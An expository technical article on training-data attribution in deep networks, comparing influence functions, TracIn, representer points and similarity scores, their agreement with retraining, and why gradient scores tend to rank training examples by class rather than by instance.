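# Similarity-based and sensitivity-based instance attribution in deep networks: why gradient influence scores can explain the class and not the instance

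## What does it mean to attribute a prediction to training examples?

Instance attribution scores each example in a machine-learning model's training data, such as a photograph, sentence or record, for its part in one prediction. The better-known saliency methods instead mark the pixels or words of the input that mattered. Instance attribution is also called training-data attribution or influence analysis, and researchers use it to explain single predictions and to look for mislabelled or poisoned data.

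Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a deep image classifier on photographs of animals, and it classified a photograph of an antelope as a deer. To explain the error, we can ask which training photographs would have changed the prediction had they been absent, or which ones the network treats as most similar to the antelope photograph. These questions are easy to confuse but can have different answers. A training photograph of a deer in the same pose may be the most similar, yet removing it may not change the prediction, because hundreds of other deer photographs would keep the decision boundary in place. A mislabelled photograph that only faintly resembles the antelope may have helped to move that boundary.

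Sensitivity-based methods address the effect of removing a training example by scoring how much the loss or output would respond to a change in that example's weight in training. Similarity-based methods score a training example by how close it is to the test input in a representation the model computes.

### The leave-one-out effect

The question about absence has an exact form. Let the training set hold examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters after training on all of them, and $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without $z_i$. The loss $L$ measures how badly the model fits an example; for a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. The leave-one-out effect of $z_i$ on a test example $z_t$ is then

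$$L(z_t;\theta_{-i})-L(z_t;\theta).$$

A positive value means that removing $z_i$ raises the loss on the test example, so $z_i$ had been helping. Which examples count as helpful depends on the label paired with the test input. They are the ones that pushed the model towards the right answer if the label is the true one, antelope, and the ones that supported the mistake if it is the predicted one, deer. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) allows any label, whereas *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) uses the predicted one.

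Measuring the effect directly for every example in a training set of $n$ examples requires training $n+1$ models. Even that is too few, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, because two runs on identical data can end in different models, and this variation is hard to tell apart from the effect of one missing example. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, reports training 2,550 models to measure the effects of 50 examples out of 1,024 text sequences on a small language model. Each of 50 random seeds was used to train one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, with the same initialisation and order of examples within a seed. Few people can repeat that for a large model and millions of examples, so there is interest in methods that need no retraining.

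### Gradients, the Hessian and the last layer

These methods use derivatives of the loss. The loss gradient $\nabla L(z;\theta)$ is the vector of slopes of the loss on example $z$ with respect to each parameter, and a training step on $z$ moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves as the parameters move in a given direction.

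The last layer of a deep classifier is a linear layer, a matrix $W$. It maps the input's representation, a vector $f$, to class scores $Wf$, which the softmax function converts into probabilities $p$. The residual is $r=p-e_y$, where $e_y$ is the one-hot label, a vector with a one in the place of the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. For example, if a network gives a training photograph labelled zebra the probabilities 0.1 for deer, 0.3 for antelope and 0.6 for zebra, the residual is $(0.1,\,0.3,\,-0.4)$. An example that the model fits well has a residual close to zero.

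### Three sensitivity-based methods

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed their tool from robust statistics. Instead of deleting an example, they consider what happens when its weight in the training loss grows by a tiny amount $\epsilon$. If the parameters sit at the minimum of the training loss, a quadratic approximation around that minimum gives the answer without retraining: the parameters shift by $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$ per unit of $\epsilon$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss converts it into a change in the test loss. With the sign set so that helpful examples get positive scores, the influence function is

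$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i,z_t)=\nabla L(z_t;\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta).$$

Deleting an example is the same as changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the score divided by $n$ estimates the leave-one-out effect. A training example scores high when its gradient is large and points the same way as the test gradient, after $H^{-1}$ corrects for the rest of the training set. One example can move the parameters only a little in directions that would sharply increase the loss on the other training examples, but it can move them further in directions where the loss is flat. Sign conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang give helpful examples negative scores, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the convention adopted here.

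The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex and that the parameters are at its exact minimum. Neither condition is guaranteed for deep networks, but logistic regression meets both well enough. Koh and Liang tested a logistic regression model on a handwritten digit it had misclassified. They retrained the model 500 times, each time leaving out one of the 500 training examples with the largest scores, and found that the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones.

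TracIn, the method of Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run itself. Each time gradient descent uses $z_i$ for an update, the loss on the test example falls or rises a little, and the sum of these changes is the share of $z_i$. When every update uses a single example, the shares of all training examples add up exactly to the fall in the test loss between the start and the end of training. For a small step of size $\eta$ the change is close to $\eta$ times the dot product of the two loss gradients. Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usable version sums over $k$ saved states of the model, called checkpoints:

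$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,z_t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta_j\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(z_t;\theta_j).$$

A positive dot product means that a training step on $z_i$ would lower the test loss. Garima and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. The method needs no Hessian and no exact minimum, but it approximates the whole training run using gradients at a few checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists this approximation as a possible source of error.

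TracIn does not estimate the leave-one-out effect, and the two can differ, for example, when the training set contains near-copies. Suppose two almost identical photographs together account for a prediction. Deleting either one changes little because the other remains, so both have a leave-one-out effect near zero. TracIn gives both a high score, which Garima and colleagues regard as an advantage of their method. That is a fair claim when the goal is to explain the prediction, but a user who wants to know what would happen if one photograph were deleted needs the leave-one-out effect.

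Representer point selection comes from the antelope study and concerns only the last layer. Yeh and colleagues assume that training penalises large last-layer weights with a term $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ and has reached a point where the gradient is zero. The pull of the data and the pull of the penalty then cancel exactly, and solving for $W$ shows it to be a weighted sum of training representations. The class scores of a test input therefore split into one contribution per training example:

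$$Wf_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,f_i^{\top}f_t,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i;\theta)}{\partial (Wf_i)}.$$

With softmax and the logarithmic loss, the derivative in this formula is the residual $r_i$. The zebra photograph above therefore raises the zebra score of every test input whose representation has a positive dot product with its own, in proportion to 0.4, and lowers the antelope score in proportion to 0.3. Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its contribution is positive and inhibitory if it is negative. If a network was trained without the penalty, they refit its last layer with the penalty to reproduce the network's own outputs instead of the labels.

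The decomposition explains a class score rather than a loss, which can confuse readers comparing methods. In TracIn's terms, an example that raises the predicted class's score is a proponent if the prediction is right, but an opponent if it is wrong, because it then increases the loss on the true label. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison, influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect, while TracIn and representer points do not.

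### Measures of similarity

Similarity-based methods need much less machinery. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, use three measures on the representations $f_i$ and $f_t$ that enter the last layer:

$$-\lVert f_t-f_i\rVert^2,\qquad f_t^{\top}f_i,\qquad \cos(f_t,f_i)=\frac{f_t^{\top}f_i}{\lVert f_t\rVert\,\lVert f_i\rVert}.$$

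Negative Euclidean distance gives the highest scores to training examples whose representations are closest to that of the test input. The dot product depends on length as well as agreement in direction, so a training example with a very long representation can score high against many test inputs. Cosine similarity compares only direction.

Any of these measures could also compare raw pixels, but the score would be the same for a trained network and an untrained one, so Hanawa and colleagues include such scores only as a baseline. The remedy is to measure distance between the last hidden units of the trained network, an approach that *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) traces to earlier work by Caruana and colleagues. This score depends on the model through the representation it computes, but it does not use the training example's label or the loss.

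### Global, class-level and instance-level rankings

Each of these scores ranks the training examples for each test input. A ranking is global if it is the same for all test inputs, class-level if it is the same for all test inputs of one class, and instance-level if it is specific to each test input. The table gives invented top-three lists for four test photographs, with numbers identifying the training photographs.

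| Test photograph | Global ranking | Class-level ranking | Instance-level ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antelope in tall grass | 17, 4, 88 | 4, 31, 52 | 23, 9, 61 |
| Antelope beside a fence | 17, 4, 88 | 4, 31, 52 | 70, 31, 12 |
| Zebra at a waterhole | 17, 4, 88 | 17, 66, 90 | 45, 66, 3 |
| Zebra foal | 17, 4, 88 | 17, 66, 90 | 81, 28, 90 |

Real methods rarely fit one column perfectly, but all three patterns occur in practice. Hanawa and colleagues applied influence functions and the plain gradient dot product to a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A few training images with unusually large gradients repeatedly ranked highest, whatever the class of the test image, which is close to a global ranking. Garima and colleagues had the same problem with a text classifier. Misclassified training examples were strong proponents or opponents of many different test examples,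 and the researchers filtered them out before showing their lists.

The antelopes illustrate attribution at the class level. The network misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, 12 of them as deer. The same four training photographs were among the strongest inhibitory examples for all 12. At the instance level, *RelatIF* (2020) proposes a variant of influence functions and describes the variant's top examples as seeming more specific to the test input than the atypical or misclassified ones that influence functions tend to return.

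In the workshop abstract *On the Support Vector Effect in DNNs*, Amin and Khanna generalize from such observations and argue that sensitivity-based methods tend to behave as class-level methods, although they are meant to work at the instance level.

This criticism matters most to a user who asks about one error. A class-level list is by definition the same for an antelope the network got wrong and one it got right, so it cannot explain the difference between them. In the study by Yeh and colleagues, the network classified 166 test antelopes correctly. If the same four photographs also head the lists for those 166, we can learn something from them about how the network handles antelopes in general, but nothing about why it failed on these 12.

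How to repair an error also depends on whether the attribution explains the class or the instance. Garima and colleagues show a photograph of a microphone that a network classified as a band-aid. The microphones among the photograph's top proponents differ from it in style, so the researchers suggest adding training images that resemble it. They could not have reached this advice from a list that was the same for every microphone.

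Class-level lists are still useful, because a list shared by a dozen errors is a good way to find a fault in the dataset. The four photographs in the antelope study contain antelopes, but their labels name another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues infer that these labels led the network to suppress the antelope class when a small antelope appears beside something larger, and they propose removing such images or allowing several labels per image.

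A separate list for every test input is not enough by itself, since a random number generator could produce one. The true leave-one-out effects could also conceivably be much the same for all test inputs of a class. A class-level ranking would then be accurate about the effects of deletion, and any disappointment would come from the question the user asked rather than from an error in the method.

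### Two questions, and a score between them

Sensitivity and similarity can diverge even in a very simple model. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at the training images that affected the prediction for one test image of a 7. Many of the harmful ones were correctly labeled 7s, but they were so different from the test image by the model's measure that training on them made the model less confident that the test image was a 7. A plain dot product between the images cannot show this harm, because pixel values are never negative and so no pair of images can have a negative score. In language classifiers built on the pretrained model BERT, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the rankings from similarity and those from gradients. They warn that similarity is not guaranteed to reflect influence at all.

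Researchers define the scope of the field differently. Poché and colleagues treat similar examples and influential instances as separate kinds of explanation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. A similarity score meets this definition only to the extent that it predicts such a change. The same paper describes the benchmark evidence as conflicting on whether simple similarity performs as well as gradient methods.

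The gradient cosine belongs to neither family cleanly. It is the dot product of two examples' loss gradients after each gradient has shrunk or grown to length one:

$$\mathrm{GC}(z_i,z_t)=\frac{\nabla L(z_i;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z_t;\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(z_i;\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L(z_t;\theta)\rVert}.$$

The measure proposed by Charpiat and colleagues has the same ingredients as TracIn, but it is based on the idea of similarity. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021), they base similarity on the network's ability to distinguish two inputs. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) describes their criterion as how much a parameter change that alters the output for one input also alters the output for the other. Two inputs are similar when it is hard to change the network's output for one without changing its output for the other.

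Charpiat and colleagues compare gradients of the output, which don't depend on the label. Hanawa and colleagues use gradients of the loss, so the training example's label matters, as it does in the sensitivity-based methods. Scaling the gradients to unit length discards their magnitude. A badly fitted example with a large gradient and a well-fitted one with a small gradient can therefore receive the same score, although a training step on the badly fitted one would change the model much more. This means the gradient cosine cannot estimate the size of a leave-one-out effect, even though it was the best of the scores Hanawa and colleagues tested at returning training examples of the right class.

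## How reliable are influence scores on deep networks?

Researchers can check influence functions by deleting training examples and retraining the model. The estimates match the results of retraining for logistic regression, but for deep networks the match ranges from good to nonexistent, and researchers disagree about whether the estimates or the retraining cause the mismatch.

### What the derivation assumes

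The derivation of influence scores assumes that the loss is strictly convex, that training has reached an exact minimum, and that the change in a training example's weight is small enough for the parameters to change in proportion to it. All three assumptions usually fail for deep networks.

A strictly convex loss has a single minimum, so training without $z_i$ can lead to only one model. A network with more parameters than training examples can have many minima, and the one it reaches depends on its initial weights. The loss may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the influence formula is then undefined. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces the Hessian $H$ with $H+\mu I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mu$ is a small positive constant. This adds the same curvature in every direction, and a large enough $\mu$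 makes the matrix invertible.

Deep networks also rarely reach an exact minimum, because people stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. If we then delete an example and resume training, the parameters move partly because the example is gone and partly because the network was still learning from the others. Influence functions leave out the effect of the extra training.

Deleting an example changes its weight by $1/n$, which is small but not infinitesimal. The influence formula treats the curvature of the loss as fixed, although the deleted example contributed to it. That contribution is negligible when examples far outnumber parameters. When parameters outnumber examples, a single example can supply much of the curvature in some direction, and the formula underestimates how far deleting it moves the parameters in that direction.

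Inverting the Hessian $H$ of a network with $d$ parameters takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, so researchers use iterative methods to approximate the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient. These approximations add further error to the influence scores.

### Agreement with retraining

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compares influence functions with retraining on networks of increasing size. Its main measure is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

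They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, because the networks it requires are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, deleted one example and continued training for another 7,500 steps. The comparison covered the test input with the highest loss and the top sixth of the training examples. A network with one hidden layer of five units reached a correlation of 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it.

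Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it and increased the sharpest curvature of the loss. Basu and colleagues suspect that this curvature explains part of the decline. Stronger weight decay reduced the curvature of a deeper network and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

For larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues picked the 40 training images with the highest scores for each test image and retrained without each one in turn, for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows their Spearman correlations on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. "Highest" and "median" refer to the test image's loss.

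| Network | MNIST, highest | MNIST, median | MNIST, highest, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, highest, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
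| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The MNIST results support the claim that influence scores are fragile. Only the small convolutional network, with 2,600 parameters, has a high correlation for both test images. The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. For three of the five networks, influence scores agreed better with retraining when the network had no weight decay, so the finding from Iris does not hold in general.

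Each figure in the table also comes from a single test image, and the correlation varies widely from one test image to another. When Basu and colleagues trained the small network on a tenth of MNIST, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. Agreement was much worse for training images at the 30th percentile of the scores than for those at the top, so the figures in the table probably overstate agreement across the whole ranking.

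Correlations were low on larger datasets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the Spearman correlation over several test images was 0.11. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted the ImageNet retraining as well as the scores. When they trained the network for two more passes through the data without deleting any images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph.

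### Noise in the retraining

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested the reliability of retraining on much smaller problems. They trained networks to tell 0 from 1 in MNIST, using about 1,000 examples, and A from B in CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, using about 800. They measured the leave-one-out effects twice, changing only the random initial weights. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of effects, which compares values instead of ranks, was 0.04 on MNIST and 0.01 on CoMNIST. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 19% of their examples on MNIST and 12% on CoMNIST, compared with 10% expected by chance.

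A low correlation with one round of retraining is therefore weak evidence against a score. That does not make influence functions reliable, because they were just as unstable. Even with the exact Hessian, the correlation between influence scores computed from two sets of initial weights was 0.02 on MNIST and zero on CoMNIST.

K and Søgaard propose averaging over many trained models. They computed each average from 20 models and compared it with an average from 20 others. For leave-one-out effects on MNIST, the correlation rose from 0.24 for single models to 0.60 for the averages. It stayed close to zero on CoMNIST, and averaging did not improve the correlation for influence functions on either dataset.

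The tasks may be part of the reason. The networks were at least 95% accurate and had hundreds of similar examples to learn from, so deleting one may have had too little effect to distinguish from noise. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports much greater stability for self-influence, the score of a training example for its own loss. The researchers trained a question-answering model and a translation model twice each, changing the initial weights, data order and batch size together. The Spearman correlations between runs were between 0.73 and 0.95. This is encouraging for finding bad data, but self-influence involves no test input, so it cannot explain a prediction.

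Newer methods are designed to account for randomness in the score. *f-INE* (2025) treats estimating influence as a hypothesis test. Across three random seeds, its scores varied 64% less, relative to their mean, than those of LESS, a gradient-based method for selecting training data.

### The proximal Bregman response function

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accept that influence scores fail to match retraining in deep networks, but argue that the scores closely approximate a different quantity.

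To find it, they move from retraining to influence functions one change at a time. They begin with a network retrained without $z_i$ from its original random weights. Next they retrain from the weights reached by training on all the data, which can lead to a different minimum. They then penalize moving away from those weights, as damping does, and remove the effect of the extra training. Finally, they replace the exact response with a linear approximation and solve the resulting equations approximately.

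In models ranging from small image classifiers to a two-layer language model, the starting weights, the penalty and the extra training accounted for most of the gap. The errors from the linear approximation and the solver were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues therefore define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which leaves out those two approximations.

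Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, $\theta'$ any candidate for the new ones, and $h(x;\theta)$ the class scores of the network. The PBRF is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PBRF}}(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j\big(h(x_j;\theta'),h(x_j;\theta)\big)-\epsilon\,L(z_i;\theta')+\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2,$$

and $\epsilon=1/n$ corresponds to deleting $z_i$. The middle term rewards a higher loss on $z_i$, and the last one keeps the parameters near their old values. The sum keeps the predictions on the training data near their old values too, using the Bregman divergence

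$$D_j(u,v)=\ell(u,y_j)-\ell(v,y_j)-\nabla\ell(v,y_j)^{\top}(u-v),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the class scores. The divergence measures how far the loss at the new scores $u$ lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old scores $v$. If $\ell$ is convex, it is never negative, and it is zero when the scores have not changed.

With the logarithmic loss, minimising this sum is equivalent to training the network on its own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. The zebra photograph from the earlier example would have the target $(0.1,\,0.3,\,0.6)$ instead of $(0,\,0,\,1)$, and its residual would be zero. Every other training example would also have a zero residual, so the trained parameters are at the minimum when $\epsilon=0$, however early training stopped.

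The PBRF describes how a trained network would change if it had to get worse at $z_i$ while changing its predictions and weights as little as possible. This is closer to forgetting an example than to never having trained on it.

Bae and colleagues tested the idea by deleting randomly chosen training examples from MNIST, one at a time. They measured the change in test loss in three ways, and the table gives the Spearman correlation between each measurement and the change predicted using influence functions.

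| Network | Retraining from the original weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Basu and colleagues also retrained from the trained weights, but found a positive correlation for VGG13 rather than a negative one. One likely reason is that they deleted top-scoring examples instead of random ones. The studies also disagree about the effect of depth. Bae and colleagues found that depth had no strong effect on the gaps in their experiments.

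The correlations with the PBRF show that influence functions approximate a definite quantity, but it may not be the one the user wants to know. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective tailored to be close to influence functions. Bae and colleagues argue that common uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not depend on exact retraining. That seems fair for cleaning data, but the PBRF is a poor substitute for retraining when the user asks whether the network would still have called the antelope a deer without a certain training photograph.

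Later work has largely adopted the new interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it for language models and replaces the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs, so it has no negative eigenvalues when $\ell$ is convex. *Steering by Influence* describes the resulting score as the exact influence on the PBRF. This is true for an infinitesimal change in a training example's weight, but deleting the example entirely still requires the linear approximation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original method.

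The older objections persist. *Under the Influence* (2026) still takes the leave-one-out effect as the target and gives theoretical reasons why influence functions may not work well for language models, including the randomness of retraining and a tendency to miss the effects of groups of examples.

### Damping and other settings

In the PBRF, the damping $\mu$ controls how strongly the weights are held near their old values. Changing it therefore changes both what the score approximates and how stable the calculation is. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much such settings matter for influence functions, TracIn and other gradient methods, using an MNIST classifier, a classifier for two CIFAR classes and the language model GPT-2.

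Their measure was the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and take the Spearman correlation between those sums and the retrained models' outputs on a test input. It tests predictions about large groups of examples rather than single ones.

Raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this score for one version of influence functions. The best settings differed from one model to another. For one method, gradients from the fifth training epoch gave the best result on MNIST but a poor one on the CIFAR classes. The effect of one setting also depended on others. TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, seemed to get worse when it kept more dimensions, but the extra dimensions helped when damping was stronger.

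Benchmarks usually adopt the settings from the paper that introduced each method, so part of the difference between methods may come from tuning. However, tuning takes a lot of compute because the linear datamodeling score requires retraining. Wang and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing the damping without retraining and report good results with several methods and datasets.

Another proposed remedy is to compute influence at flat minima of the validation loss. *Distill on a Diet* (2026), a paper on data pruning, credits Ye and colleagues with an accurate version of influence functions that uses this approach. It also says that several faster approximations have not closed the gap between estimated and true influence.

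### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, address the curvature that disappears with a deleted example. For logistic regression with two classes, they multiply the usual influence of each training example by

$$\frac{1}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is here the Hessian of the summed loss, not the average. The quantity $h_i$, called leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the share of the curvature that the example supplies in its own direction. With $h_i=0.01$ the correction is about 1%, and with $h_i=0.5$ the estimate doubles.

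The correction was tested on image, text and audio datasets by removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled estimates followed the true effects closely in most cases, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. On a task of classifying cats and dogs, the ordinary scores also ranked groups of examples in the wrong order.

Their theory supports the same conclusion. In an idealised linear regression with 10,000 examples and 2,500 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rescaled estimate stays close to a single Newton step, a more exact calculation, as long as the number of deletions is well below 200. An earlier guarantee for influence functions would not cover even one deletion.

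These results are for logistic and linear regression. Most of the experiments used fixed representations from a pretrained network as inputs, which resembles retraining only the last layer of a deep classifier. The results do not show that rescaling works when the earlier layers can change too.

### When only the final model is available

Someone who downloads a published model often has neither the training code nor the checkpoints, and so cannot measure leave-one-out effects or compute the usual version of TracIn. Wei and colleagues argue that the sensible question in this case is how sensitive the finished model is to an example, since its past contribution is out of reach. They train the model further on all the data, train it further without $z_i$, and compare the results:

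$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(z_t;\theta+\Delta_{-i,\xi})-L(z_t;\theta+\Delta_{\xi})\big].$$

Here $\Delta_{-i,\xi}$ and $\Delta_{\xi}$ are the changes in the parameters without and with the example, and $\xi$ is the random order of the data. The subtraction removes the effect of extra training and the average over $\xi$ reduces the noise, two problems that had undermined earlier comparisons with retraining.

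Wei and colleagues used this standard, with 100 random orders, to compare eight gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 images and the sentiment-labelled sentences of SST-2. The gradient dot product was among the best methods after a little further training, but its agreement with the standard declined as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but their highest agreement was lower. The gradient cosine was generally worse than the dot product, and Wei and colleagues note that their theory does not support scaling the gradients.

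On CIFAR-10 and SST-2, the scores from all the methods agreed much less with the results of further training, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not approximate those results at all. The scores on these networks therefore remain unreliable even when the standard is changed to further training, which allows for early stopping and averages out much of the randomness.

### Inaccurate scores and class-level scores

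The tests described so far measure accuracy. A score can pass them and still have the fault that Amin and Khanna describe, because most of them evaluate the ranking for one test input at a time. Suppose four training photographs have the following true effects on two antelope photographs, and a method produces the same set of scores for both antelopes. The numbers are invented.

| Training photograph | True effect, antelope A | True effect, antelope B | Score for both |
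|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 31 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 23 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation between scores and true effects is 0.98 for each antelope, because most of the effect is common to both and the method estimates that part correctly. But the method misses the only difference between them, which is that photograph 23 matters for A and photograph 70 matters for B.

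A list of influential training images can also look relevant but be inaccurate. In the study by Basu and colleagues, the top 25 training images for an ImageNet photograph of a kit fox included red wolves, basenjis and dingoes, as well as a common iguana and an African elephant. Many of these seem reasonable, yet the kit fox photograph was one of the two test images with correlations below 0.15.

Stability across random seeds doesn't show that influence scores are reliable either, since a list that depends only on the class could be very stable. K and Søgaard found representer points and the gradient dot product among the more stable methods on CoMNIST, with Spearman correlations of about 0.9 after a change of initial weights. They then added a small visual trigger to some training images of the letter A and relabelled them as B. For test images with the same trigger, TracIn and the gradient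 cosine picked out the altered training images, but representer points and the gradient dot product did not, even after averaging over 20 models.

Correcting inaccurate scores may therefore leave class-level rankings as they were. Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction depends only on the training example, so it multiplies that example's score by the same factor for every test input. If the scores for two antelopes were proportional before the correction, they will remain proportional.

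## How does a gradient score come to rank training examples by class?

In the last layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the dot product of their residuals multiplied by the dot product of their representations. A few training examples with much larger residuals than the rest can therefore rank highest for every test input of a class, even when they don't closely resemble any of those inputs.

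### Residuals times representations

The class scores are $Wf$. Raising the weight that links feature $b$ to class $a$ raises the score of class $a$ in proportion to $f_b$, and the loss changes with that score at the rate $r_a$. The slope of the loss with respect to this weight is therefore $r_a f_b$, and the whole gradient is the matrix $rf^{\top}$. To take the dot product of two such gradients, we multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

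$$\nabla_W L(z_i)\cdot\nabla_W L(z_t)=\sum_{a,b}r_{i,a}f_{i,b}\,r_{t,a}f_{t,b}=(r_i^{\top}r_t)\,(f_i^{\top}f_t).$$

The second factor is the dot-product similarity of the two representations. The labels, and how well the network fits them, enter the score only through the first factor.

Suppose the network only has to tell antelopes from deer. The two probabilities add up to one, so the two entries of a residual are equal and opposite. If $q$ is the predicted probability of antelope minus the label (1 for antelope, 0 for deer), the residual is $(q,-q)$ and the score becomes

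$$2\,q_i\,q_t\,f_i^{\top}f_t.$$

For any one test photograph, $q_t$ is fixed, so its size scales every score equally and cannot change their order. *RelatIF* makes the same point about the norm of the whole test gradient. The sign of $q_t$ splits the list by label. If the test photograph is labelled antelope, $q_t$ is negative, and so is $q_i$ for every training photograph labelled antelope. Those photographs get positive scores and the ones labelled deer get negative scores, provided the similarities are positive. Similarities can't be negative in a network like ResNet, where the representation has no negative entries.

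So only the test representation $f_t$ can change the order of the training photographs within a label, and whether it does depends on how much the training residuals differ.

### A worked example

In this example, three training photographs, A, B and C, are labelled antelope. A and B show antelopes, and the network gives each a probability of 0.99 for that label. C shows a deer, and its probability for the label is only 0.1. The similarities below are invented, and the scores leave out the factor that all three photographs share.

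| Training photograph | Size of residual | Similarity to test 1 | Similarity to test 2 | Score for test 1 | Score for test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.270 | 0.270 |

The gradient score puts C first for both test photographs. Similarity alone puts A first for test 1 and B first for test 2, with C last each time.

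The arithmetic that ranks C first is correct. Considering only the last layer, a small training step on C would reduce the loss on test 1 27 times as much as the same step on A would. But C has the same 27-fold advantage over the better of A and B for test 2, so we learn nothing from C about what distinguishes the two test photographs.

The gradient score still ranks A and B in the right order behind C. With ten photographs like C and thousands like A and B, the same ten could top the list for every antelope. The rankings would then differ between antelopes only from eleventh place down, so a user who looks at the top three would not see the differences.

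In general, if $s_A$ and $s_C$ are the similarities of A and C to the test input and both are positive, C outranks A when

$$\frac{|q_C|}{|q_A|}>\frac{s_A}{s_C}.$$

The residuals here differ by a factor of 90, while the similarities for test 1 differ by a factor of only 3.3. C would rank below A only if its similarity to the test photograph were less than a ninetieth of A's. The residuals affect the rankings only through their relative sizes, so multiplying them all by ten would change nothing.

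A list can also become class-level without uneven residuals. If the representations of all test antelopes point in the same direction, $f_i^{\top}f_t$ ranks the training photographs in the same order for every one. Switching from gradients to last-layer similarity would not help in that case, because the representation has already lost the differences between the antelopes.

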